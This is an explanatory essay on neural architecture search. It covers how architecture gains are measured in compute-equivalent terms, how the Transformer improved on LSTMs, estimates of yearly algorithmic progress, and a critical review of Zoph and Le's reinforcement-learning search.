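# Neural architecture search: could an AI system find far better network designs than people, and would anyone notice in time?

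## What a neural architecture is and how a better one is measured

Neural architecture search (NAS) uses a computer program, instead of a human designer, to choose the structure of a neural network. Neural networks are used for image recognition, machine translation and the language models behind chatbots. People have designed most of their structures by hand, including the Transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017 and which today's large language models are based on. Programs have been searching for structures since the late 1980s, and by 2018 some of the designs they found had beaten hand-made ones on some image tasks (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, *Neural Architecture Search*, 2018). To judge whether a program could find a design far better than any made by people, we need a unit for measuring improvement.

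### One small network

One example is a network that guesses the next character of an English text from the previous four. The text uses only the 26 letters and the space, so the network receives each character as 27 numbers, with a 1 in that character's place and 0 everywhere else. The four characters together make an input of 108 numbers.

A layer turns one row of numbers into another. In the simplest kind, a fully connected layer, each new number is a weighted sum of all the old ones, passed through an activation function. This is a fixed rule such as "replace anything negative with zero". Without an activation function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer can. The example network has three such layers, each turning 108 numbers into 108 new ones, and a final step that turns the last row into 27 probabilities, one for each possible next character.

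The weights are the multipliers in those sums. Each layer has 108 × 108 = 11,664 of them and the final step has 2,916, for a total of 37,908. They start as random numbers. During training, a program compares the network's probabilities with the character that really came next and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right character more likely. The loss, which measures the network's error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right character, averaged over the text. A network that gives all 27 symbols the same probability has a loss of 3.30, and one that always gives the right character a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Researchers mostly compare networks by validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training, because a network can memorise its training text.

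Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For networks like this one it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of characters. For each character, every weight takes one multiplication and one addition to make a guess, and about four more operations to work out the corrections. Training the example network on a million characters would therefore take about 230 billion operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, put the training compute of the largest models of the time at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, some forty trillion times as much.

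Two training runs of the same design end at slightly different losses because their weights start from different random numbers, which are set by a number called the seed. *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2019 thesis, lists this fluctuation among the drawbacks of judging a design by training it. The usual remedy is to train each design with several seeds. If the difference between two designs is smaller than the difference between two seeds of one design, the comparison doesn't show which design is better.

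### Architecture and everything else

A network's architecture is the set of operations it applies, their order and how they connect. The architecture in the example is three fully connected layers in a row, each 108 numbers wide, with that activation function. The trained weights are not part of the architecture. Loss can also fall for reasons unrelated to architecture. The training text may be cleaner or better chosen. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, may be better, as may the rest of the training recipe, such as how large the changes are at each stage. Or the developer may buy more chips and train a bigger network for longer.

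Telling these apart requires changing one thing while keeping the rest fixed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with a small Transformer, swapping out one component at a time and measuring how much compute the network then needed to reach a fixed validation loss. Activation functions and the encoding of word order gave small savings, and the schedule for the size of weight changes gave almost none. Normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, and the choice of optimiser gave more, though each still saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Starting from the older kind of network that preceded the Transformer, the individual gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

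Training data may matter more than architecture. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a published text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained the combinations from scratch. Validation losses on different text collections can't be meaningfully compared, so they scored the models on a set of mostly multiple-choice tests. At their largest budget, 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the newer data was worth a factor of 12.0 in compute and the newer recipes a factor of 3.7. Those recipes include optimisers and schedules as well as architecture, so architecture's own share was probably smaller still. Patel and Han do not conclude that model research mattered little, because they argue that much of it made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot detect.

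Elsken and colleagues noted that published architecture searches differed in their data preparation and training procedures, and thought these differences could conceivably have affected the reported scores more than the new architectures did.

### The three parts of a search

Elsken and colleagues divide every architecture search into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance. A toy search built on the character network has all three.

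The search space is the set of designs that the search is able to propose. Suppose that each of the three layers can be one of four kinds:

- a fully connected layer, as before;
- a convolution, which looks only at neighbouring numbers and reuses one small set of weights along the whole row;
- a recurrent layer, which works through the four characters in order and carries a running summary;
- a pooling layer, which replaces each number with the largest of its neighbours and has no weights at all.

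That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 designs. Attention, the Transformer's central operation, is not on the list, so no search in this space could find a Transformer. More generally, Elsken and colleagues note that building human knowledge into the space makes the search easier but also introduces a human bias that may exclude truly new designs. In image classification, where the spaces drew heavily on successful hand-made networks, they thought a search was unlikely to beat existing designs by much.

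The search strategy determines which designs to try. With 64 designs, the program can try them all. It can also pick designs at random or use an evolutionary search, which takes a good design, changes one layer (there are nine ways to do this), and keeps the change if the loss falls. Other strategies train a second network to propose designs, using each design's score as the reward.

Performance estimation is how the program measures a design's quality. The simplest way is to train the design fully and measure its validation loss. Training all 64 toy designs with three seeds each would take under 50 trillion operations, a modest job for one laptop. At realistic sizes, full training makes a search computationally demanding, so most searches use a proxy task, with fewer training steps, less data or a smaller version of the network. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in a later survey also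 called *Neural Architecture Search*, use the term "performance estimation" only for such shortcuts. A proxy usually understates how well a design would do, but this does no harm as long as the designs stay in the same order. Elsken and colleagues cite evidence that the order can change dramatically when the proxy differs too much from the full evaluation.

Shortcuts are unavoidable because the number of designs grows exponentially with the number of layers. Ten layers with four options each allow 1,048,576 designs, and twenty layers allow more than a trillion. At one minute per design, trying all the ten-layer networks would take about two years, and trying all the twenty-layer ones would take about two million years. These counts assume that each layer feeds only the next. If every layer in the ten-layer network can also receive the output of any earlier layer, there are 36 more yes-or-no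 choices, and the count rises to about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

Researchers set rules that keep real search spaces small. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search with Performance Prediction* (2021) describes a space from Google Brain in which the search varies only a small block of at most seven nodes and nine connections, with three operations to choose from. People fix how copies of the block stack into a network. These limits still allow about 423,000 distinct designs. Google's researchers trained every one of them several times and published the results as a benchmark, so that others can test a search strategy by looking up scores.

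### Compute-equivalent gain

A fall in loss from 1.90 to 1.80 is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers convert improvements into compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a new design is the factor by which the old design's training compute would have to rise to reach the same loss. If the example network needs 230 billion operations to reach a loss of 1.90 and a new design needs a third as many, about 77 billion, the gain is 3.

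Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the measure to compare techniques applied after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Their calculation runs the other way round:

1. Train the old design with compute C and record its performance.
2. Train the new design with the same compute C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old design would need to match the new one.
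4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

In the example, both designs would get 230 billion operations. If the new one reached 1.80 and the old one needed 690 billion to do the same, the gain would again be 3.

The two routes agree only if the gain is the same at every compute budget. Some gains grow with compute, so Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute rather than as a single number. The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the training compute, which tends to improve a model at many tasks at once.

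Careless tuning can make one design look better than another when it isn't. Inventors usually tune their new architecture carefully but may not do the same for the old one. Both designs should be tuned to perform their best at each budget, with a sensible balance between network size and amount of training text and a good choice of how much the weights change at each step. Gundlach and colleagues describe how researchers long believed that a simple optimiser was inherently worse than the now standard one for training Transformers, until later work with the right settings found only a very small gap.

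### How fast ordinary progress runs

A gain of 3 is large or small depending on what the field achieves in a normal year. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated this from more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a known formula for the loss L of a model with N weights and D units of training text:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

Here E is the loss that no model can remove, and the other two terms are the errors caused by the limited size of the network and of its training text. The researchers then let each weight and each unit of text count for more each year, and fitted the yearly rate to the data. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is roughly a factor of 3 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. If this trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect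 as about 22,000 times more compute, while the compute that developers actually used grew about a million-fold.

A second estimate came in December 2025 from the research organisation Epoch AI and two researchers at Google DeepMind. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model. They assumed that capability rises by a fixed amount k for each unit of the logarithm of training compute, and attributed the rest of the rise to better methods. Their central estimate was a 6-fold improvement a year, with a range from 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. They could estimate k only from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Two of these gave rates of 4 and 5 times a year, and the third gave 20, which the researchers distrusted.

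Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, has since given a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, in Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His guess includes progress in the training that follows the main run. He also concedes a serious objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill, that the 2024 estimate treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date. The true growth might be as much as nine times slower once this is corrected for.

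Controlled experiments give lower figures.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it counts | Three years' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | recipes and data, at small scale | about 4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | mainly architecture and recipe, extrapolated to large scale | about 9 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 3 | all progress in the main training run, data included | 27 |
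| Ho and colleagues (2025) | about 6 | progress measured on benchmarks | about 220 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | about 10 | all training | 1,000 |

The last column comes from simple compounding, and its spread reflects how little anyone knows about the yearly rate. "Far better" here means a gain worth several years of ordinary progress. At the 2024 rate, three years' worth is a gain of 27. A design that saves a quarter of the compute is worth about three months, and a gain of 3 is worth a year, or about seven months if the 2025 estimate is closer to the truth. The bar is high, since Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the Transformer itself was a gain of 7.2, nearly two years of progress, though their interval ran from 3.3 to 45.7.

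Three questions then decide what a searched architecture is worth:

- How large was the gain over the best human design at equal compute? A weak or badly tuned rival inflates it, and so does a better recipe that came along with the new design.
- At what scale did the researchers test it? The order of designs in a small proxy task may not hold at full size.
- How much of the result had people fixed in advance, through the list of operations, the way the blocks stack and the starting design?

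## The Transformer, an architecture gain found by people

Eight researchers at Google designed the Transformer by hand and introduced it in June 2017 as a network for translating text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) credits one of them with the idea of dropping the older kind of network and another with designing and testing "countless model variants". The Transformer is the best available benchmark for a search program, because other researchers have since measured how much it improved on earlier networks and at what scale.

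### Recurrent networks

The character network in the previous section takes in exactly four characters. A recurrent network can handle a text of any length, because it works through the words one at a time and carries a running summary from each word to the next. The summary is a row of numbers that researchers call the hidden state. After word t it is

h<sub>t</sub> = f(h<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

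Here x<sub>t</sub> is the row of numbers that stands for word t, and f is a layer with the same weights at every step.

In the simplest version, every step rewrites the whole summary, so information from early words fades. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997, adds a second row of numbers, the cell, and controls it with gates, which are small layers whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate multiplies the old contents of the cell, so a 1 keeps an entry and a 0 erases it. The input gate sets how much of the new word enters the cell, and the output gate sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. An entry can therefore last many steps unchanged.

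LSTMs and similar networks were the leading models for translation and language modelling until 2017, but they were slow to train. The calculation for word 100 needs the result for word 99, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once can't process the words in parallel. Information from the first word also has to pass through 99 updates before it can affect the hundredth.

### Attention, step by step

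Attention removes the chain by connecting every word directly to every other. Researchers first added it to recurrent translators around 2014. They judged translations by BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a machine's output matches human translations. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reported that one form of attention added 2.8 points to an English–German system. Vaswani and colleagues kept the attention and removed the recurrent network.

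An attention layer multiplies each word's row of numbers by three tables of trained weights, which gives three new rows: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one word's query with another word's key gives the share that the other word contributes. The value is the content it contributes. The whole operation fits in one formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK<sup>T</sup>/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, one word per row, and d is the number of entries in a query. In the sentence "Anna hurt herself", with d = 4 and invented numbers, the query for "herself" is (2, 0, 0, 0). The keys are (2, 0, 1, 0) for "Anna", (0, 2, 0, 0) for "hurt" and (1, 0, 0, 1) for "herself".

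1. Multiply the query by each key, entry by entry, and add up the products. The scores are 4 for "Anna", 0 for "hurt" and 2 for "herself".
2. Divide by √4, which is 2. The scores become 2, 0 and 1.
3. Apply the softmax, which turns scores into shares: raise e to each score (7.39, 1 and 2.72) and divide by the total. The shares are 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245.
4. Multiply each word's value by its share and add. If the values begin with 10, 0 and 2, the new row for "herself" begins with 0.665 × 10 + 0.090 × 0 + 0.245 × 2 = 7.14.

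Two thirds of the new row for "herself" comes from "Anna". In a real network, training finds the weights that produce useful shares. The formula computes the new rows for all three words at once, because QK<sup>T</sup> is a 3 × 3 table with a score for every pair of words. A network that predicts the next word must not use later words, so it sets their scores to minus infinity, and the softmax gives them a share of zero.

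Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their score before the division has variance d, so its typical size is about √d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the softmax put nearly all the weight on one input, which leaves the training corrections too small to be useful.

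The drawback of attention is that it scores every pair of words, so a text of n words needs n² scores, or a million for 1,000 words. If each word is a row of d numbers, an attention layer takes about n²d operations and a recurrent layer about nd². For 50 words and rows of 512 numbers, that is 1.3 million operations against 13 million. Attention takes fewer operations as long as n is smaller than d. Its larger advantage is that it can process all the words at the same time instead of one after another.

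Each layer of the Transformer runs eight such attention operations side by side, followed by a small fully connected network. Six layers encode the source sentence and six write the translation. Attention alone ignores word order, so the designers added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word to mark its position.

### What the 2017 paper measured

Vaswani and colleagues trained on about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and compared their scores with published ones.

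| Network | English–German BLEU | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent translator | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Convolutional translator | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Best earlier single network | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Transformer, base size | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

The base model trained in 12 hours on eight chips. It beat the best earlier single network with a sixth of the compute, so the compute-equivalent gain on this task was above 6. On English–French, the base model scored 38.1, below several older systems, while the large model set a single-model record of 41.8.

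The comparison is looser than a modern one would be. Vaswani and colleagues did not retrain the rival designs, and they estimated the number of operations from training time and chip speed. Part of the Transformer's lead may also come from how it was trained. Training the base model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered its score by 1.2 points on a separate test set, and leaving out another training technique lowered it by half a point.

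### How the gain grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs themselves on the same web text. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million weights and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and the learning rate was tuned separately for each design. To give the LSTM a fair chance, they used one layer, which did better than two at every size, and left out dropout, which made it do worse.

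They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model can remove, from each loss and fitted a curve of the form A·C<sup>−α</sup> to the remainder, where C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute rises, so its advantage grows. Reaching a loss of 5.3 took the LSTM 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and reaching 4.4 took 29 times as much. The fitted exponents imply that this ratio nearly doubles for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

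Extending the curves beyond the measurements gives larger figures. At 2017 budgets the gain would be a factor of about 77, which Gundlach and colleagues call slightly larger than earlier estimates. They credit Ho and colleagues with a figure of 60, although the central estimate in that 2024 paper was 7.2. At 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, switching from an LSTM to an early Transformer would be worth a factor of 352, or 3,360 with later improvements included. The total is very sensitive to the exponents. Widening or narrowing the gap between them by a quarter, while keeping the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> operations fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so more tuning of LSTMs might reduce the Transformer's advantage.

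A search can be misled when a design's advantage depends on scale. For example, consider a hypothetical old design with a loss of 4·C<sup>−0.05</sup> and a new one with a loss of 5·C<sup>−0.07</sup>, where C is the scale in arbitrary units. The losses are equal when C<sup>0.02</sup> = 1.25, or C = 1.25<sup>50</sup> ≈ 70,000. A search that compared the designs below that scale would favor the old one, even though the new one has a lower loss above it.

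| Compute | Old design's loss | New design's loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.18 |
| 70,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.42 | 1.17 | 46 |

A search that gave each candidate 1,000 units of compute would discard the new design, since the old one reaches the same loss with less than a fifth as much. Training every candidate at several sizes would reveal the new design's steeper slope, but it takes more compute, and a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the loss predicted at a billion units.

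The curves of real designs may cross too. If we extend the two fitted curves downwards, the LSTM and the Transformer meet at roughly 10<sup>13</sup> operations, though this is so far below the range of the fit that the exact point is unreliable. Still, a search with proxy runs as small as the character network's, at 230 billion operations, might well have ranked the LSTM higher. Gundlach and colleagues raise the same possibility for future designs, and conclude that limits on compute would make good ideas harder to find as well as harder to use.

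### From a translation paper to GPT-3

The Transformer's lead in translation was clear immediately. Vaswani and colleagues also tested it on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, where it came close to the best specialised system after training on only 40,000 sentences. They hoped to extend it to images, audio and video, but did not claim to have found a general-purpose design for AI.

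Others established that over the next three years. In June 2018 OpenAI presented the first GPT, a Transformer trained to predict the next word in a large collection of books and then adapted to other language tasks. Google's BERT, trained to fill in missing words, followed in October 2018 and set records on a range of language tests. TechSpot, a technology news site, describes researchers as curious at first and then astonished, partly because training had become so much faster. In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, which could do many tasks after a few examples in its input and no further training. Training it took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, some 14,000 times as many as training the large Transformer of 2017.

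So language researchers took a year to recognize the Transformer's value, and its wider promise took about three years to recognize, partly because that required bigger training runs. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a design that gains more from scale becomes easier to spot as budgets grow, because even a clumsy version wins by a wide margin. If nobody had invented the Transformer, a badly built one in 2026 might still be 100 times better than an LSTM, while a good one would be 1,000 times better. This is a reason to expect a short delay at a laboratory that tests ideas at large scale, but much less so at one that runs only small tests.

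### What people have changed since 2017

Most later changes to the design have been small. When Gundlach and colleagues swapped components in a small Transformer, normalising the numbers before each operation instead of after it gave a 1.87-fold gain, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44 and a gated activation function gave 1.17. When they reversed all three changes together, along with a change to the schedule for the size of weight updates, the combined gain was only 1.33, against the 3.55 they expected from multiplying the separate results. The older Transformer's scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so these changes are worth about the same at any scale.

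Mixture of experts may be worth more. It replaces one fully connected block with many, called experts, and a small router sends each word to only a few of them. The network can then hold far more weights without doing more arithmetic per word. According to Dubach's blog essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each word or word fragment, and over 60% of the leading models of 2025 use the method. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it, but estimated from other people's results that its gain is no more than 2. Forethought cites two later papers, one estimating a gain of 7 at 10<sup>22</sup> operations and the other a gain of 20 at 10<sup>20</sup>. In both, the gain grows with compute, but the estimates of its size clearly differ.

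Other designers have tried to reduce attention's n² computation. Linear attention is a family of substitutes whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. State-space layers, of which Mamba is the best known, carry a running summary as an LSTM does, but their update rule is simple enough for a chip to process a whole passage in parallel. Since 2024 several developers have mixed such layers with ordinary attention. Dubach lists Jamba, from the Israeli company AI21, with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers; Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, with three layers of linear attention for each full one; and a small Microsoft model from 2025 that is three-quarters Mamba. The reported gains are large, including three times the output speed for Jamba and ten times for Microsoft's model, but they are gains in running a model. Dubach gives no figure for the training compute that these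 hybrids save at equal quality. He also cites a survey of the ten best models on each major benchmark, none of which had abandoned the Transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the progress they can explain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to Transformers. They attribute most of the rest to a 2022 correction in how developers divided compute between network size and training text, which was not a change of architecture. People therefore found one large architecture gain in this period and many small ones, and programs that searched for changes to the Transformer were competing with those small gains.

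### The search for a successor, and how rare large jumps are

Some of the people who built today's models want another large gain from architecture. Aidan Gomez, one of the Transformer's inventors, said in a 2024 panel discussion reported by NVIDIA that "the world needs something better than the transformer". Dubach quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as betting that someone will find an architecture that improves on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on LSTMs.

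Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who helped lead the main training of Google's Gemini models, have founded a company, Core Automation, to look for a successor to the Transformer. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives their reasons. Tworek objects that a model's weights barely change after release. The model can use new information in the text it is processing, but only a limited amount, and further training on new material can damage what it already knew. He wants the ability to keep learning built into the architecture. Anil objects to the fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations the network can do in sequence before it must produce a word. Current models get round this by writing out long chains of reasoning, which is slow and expensive. He adds that a design that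 runs badly on real chips has no practical value. These are goals for a design, and only a test at equal compute could show whether it beats the Transformer.

The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of the odds. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It measured each jump in years of earlier progress. For example, if a quantity at 600 had been rising by 2 a year and a new invention took it to 800 five years later, the rise of 200 would equal 100 years of earlier progress. It took five years, so the jump would be 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years, classed those of at least 100 years as large, and labelled a jump robust if it was a clear break from a well-established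 trend.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of ten years or more. There were 88 such jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Only ten events caused those 14, among them the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers deliberately picked technologies that looked likely to have them, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It guessed that about four would pass as large and robust on closer study, but noted that this might be too many.

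The kind of measure also matters. Features such as building height or ship size accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends tracked how well a product did its main job, which seems the closer comparison for a network's loss, and they had only two jumps, neither large. The study's two AI trends had no jumps. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of a trend only two years long.

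AI Impacts did not assess the Transformer, but its test is easy to apply. If ordinary progress triples efficiency each year, the extrapolated 77-fold gain at 2017 budgets equals about four years of progress. A ten-year jump would need a gain of about 59,000-fold.

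## Search by reinforcement learning: Zoph and Le, 2016 and 2017

Zoph and Le (2016), at Google's AI research group Google Brain, published *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* seven months before the Transformer appeared. They used a small network to propose designs for other networks, trained each proposed design, and turned its accuracy into a reward for the small network. Learning from these rewards, a method called reinforcement learning, made the small network more likely to propose designs like the successful ones. White and colleagues, in their survey *Neural Architecture Search*, credit this result with starting the modern revival of the field.

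### The controller

Zoph and Le call the proposing network the controller. It describes each network it proposes as a string of choices. Their image networks consist of convolutional layers, whose small grids of reused weights are called filters. For each layer, the controller picks a filter height (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), a filter width (the same four options) and a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). The string "3, 5, 48" stands for a layer with 48 filters, each 3 pixels high and 5 wide. With 15 such layers, there are about 10<sup>27</sup> possible strings.

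The controller is an LSTM with two layers of 35 units each. At each step it gives every option a probability, a program draws one option at random according to those probabilities, and the controller receives that choice as its next input, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. The controller also uses a form of attention to decide which earlier layers feed directly into each new one. The designs themselves could not contain attention, because Zoph and Le had not included it among the options.

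One round of the search on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, goes as follows:

1. The controller writes a string, and a program builds the network that the string describes.
2. The network trains for 50 passes over 45,000 images.
3. The program measures its accuracy on 5,000 other images after each of the last five passes, takes the best figure and cubes it. This is the reward.
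4. The program adjusts the controller's weights and the next round starts.

Cubing the accuracy makes good designs stand out. Accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 differ by 0.1, but their cubes differ by 0.217. The reward doesn't depend on a network's size or the compute needed to run it.

Zoph and Le ran 800 of these training jobs at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips commonly used to train networks. The search covered 12,800 designs, starting with six-layer networks and adding two layers after every 1,600 designs.

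### The REINFORCE rule

Ordinary training can't adjust the controller, because no smooth formula links its weights to the accuracy of the network it described. Zoph and Le used a rule from 1992 called REINFORCE, which estimates the right adjustment from sampled designs and their rewards:

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/m) Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> ∇ log P(a<sub>t</sub> | a<sub>t−1</sub>, …, a<sub>1</sub>; θ) × (R<sub>k</sub> − b)

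- θ is the controller's weights, and J(θ) is the average reward that a controller with those weights would earn.
- ∇ means the direction and rate of steepest increase when the weights change.
- m is the number of designs in the batch, and k counts through them.
- t counts through the choices in one design, and a<sub>t</sub> is the choice made at step t.
- P(a<sub>t</sub> | …) is the probability that the controller gave to that choice, given the choices before it.
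- R<sub>k</sub> is the reward of design k.
- b is the baseline, a running average of the accuracies of earlier designs.

If a design beats the baseline, the formula is positive and every choice in that design becomes more likely, while a result below the baseline makes them all less likely. The rule gives every choice in a design the same credit or blame, so it takes many designs to find out which choice mattered.

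Suppose the controller makes one decision, between a 3×3 filter and a 5×5 filter, and holds one score for each. Both scores start at 0, so the softmax gives each filter a probability of 0.5. The gradient of log P is 1 − P for the score of the chosen filter and −P for the score of the other. The batch contains one design with the 3×3 filter and a reward of 0.9, and one with the 5×5 filter and a reward of 0.8. The baseline is 0.85.

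| Filter drawn | Reward minus baseline | Gradient of log P (3×3 score, 5×5 score) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | +0.05 | (+0.5, −0.5) | (+0.025, −0.025) |
| 5×5 | −0.05 | (−0.5, +0.5) | (+0.025, −0.025) |

The average of the two products is (+0.025, −0.025). With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.025 and −0.025, and the probability of the 3×3 filter rises from 50% to 51.25%. If every later update equalled its expected value, the probability would reach 90% after about 66 updates.

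Without the baseline, the products would be (+0.45, −0.45) and (−0.4, +0.4). Their average is the same as with the baseline, which is why subtracting it doesn't bias the rule. The baseline matters when chance gives an unbalanced batch. If both designs had used the 5×5 filter, the update without the baseline would have been (−0.4, +0.4), raising the worse filter's probability to 69%. With the baseline, the same batch still moves the controller towards the 3×3 filter.

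### What the first search found

Zoph and Le took the design with the best validation accuracy, tried several learning rates and other training settings on it, and trained it fully with the best ones. They compared it with published networks designed by people. The best of these were DenseNets, in which each layer receives the output of many earlier layers.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Weights | Test error |
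|---|---|---|
| Searched, 15 layers, no pooling | 4.2 million | 5.50% |
| Searched, 39 layers, with pooling | 7.1 million | 4.47% |
| DenseNet | 7.0 million | 4.10% |
| Searched, 39 layers, 40 filters added to each layer | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| DenseNet | 27.2 million | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC, a later version | 25.6 million | 3.46% |

The headline result was an error rate of 3.65%, which beat one DenseNet by 0.09 percentage points, or nine images in a test set of 10,000. The network also ran 1.05 times as fast. The newer DenseNet did better with fewer weights, though Zoph and Le point out that it uses a weight-saving technique they had not used. At about 7 million weights, the human design had the lower error. The abstract on Google's research site, which lists the paper under Zoph (2017), gives an error of 3.84%, slightly worse than the best human design.

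People also made many of the design choices. Zoph and Le allowed pooling only at layers 13 and 24, and had the controller design 13 layers, each of which they expanded into a block of three. They then added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the error by 0.82 points, nine times the margin over DenseNet. When the controller could also choose the stride, which is how far a filter moves at each step, the best error was 6.01% instead of 5.50%, so the extra freedom did not help.

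In the second experiment, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the rule that updates the running summary. The network using the cell had to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The search space was a tree of operations with eight input pairs. At each node the controller chose whether to add or multiply the two inputs and which of four activation functions to apply. This gives about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible cells, of which the search could test 15,000.

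Researchers score this task by perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 62 corresponds to guessing among 62 equally likely words. The cell found by search reached 62.4 with 54 million weights, while the best earlier network, designed by hand, reached 66.0 with 24 million. A version of the searched cell with 25 million weights scored 64.0, so its lead at nearly equal size was 2.0 points, compared with the 3.6 reported in the abstract. That version also ran more than twice as fast as the earlier network.

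This was the better of the two results, but Zoph and Le had run a grid search over the learning rate, dropout and other settings for their own cell. *Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs* (2017) notes that no standard LSTM had received the same tuning, which may account for much of the gain.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested the objection in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* by tuning all the designs equally with an automatic tuner and giving each the same number of weights.

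| Penn Treebank test perplexity | 10 million weights | 24 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, best depth | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network (hand-made, the earlier record holder) | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| Searched cell | 62.7 | 59.7 |

Melis and colleagues count a gap of 1.0 as reliable, so the twenty-year-old LSTM beat the searched cell at both sizes. Tuning mattered more than the choice of cell. The best LSTM Zoph and Le listed scored 68.5 with 51 million weights, ten points worse than the LSTM Melis and colleagues tuned, which had fewer than half as many weights. On a second text collection, about twice the size, the LSTM led by 65.9 to 69.8. Melis and colleagues suggest that the search may have fitted its cell too closely to the Penn Treebank. However, they tested the searched cell with only a single layer on these two collections, and a single-layer LSTM with 24 million weights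 was level with it on the Penn Treebank, scoring 59.5.

Zoph and Le also put their cell into Google's recurrent translation system without further tuning. With the same amount of computation, it added 0.5 BLEU points on English–German. The base Transformer, designed by hand a few months later, scored 2.7 points above Google's published recurrent translator on the same language pair.

### From whole networks to a repeatable cell

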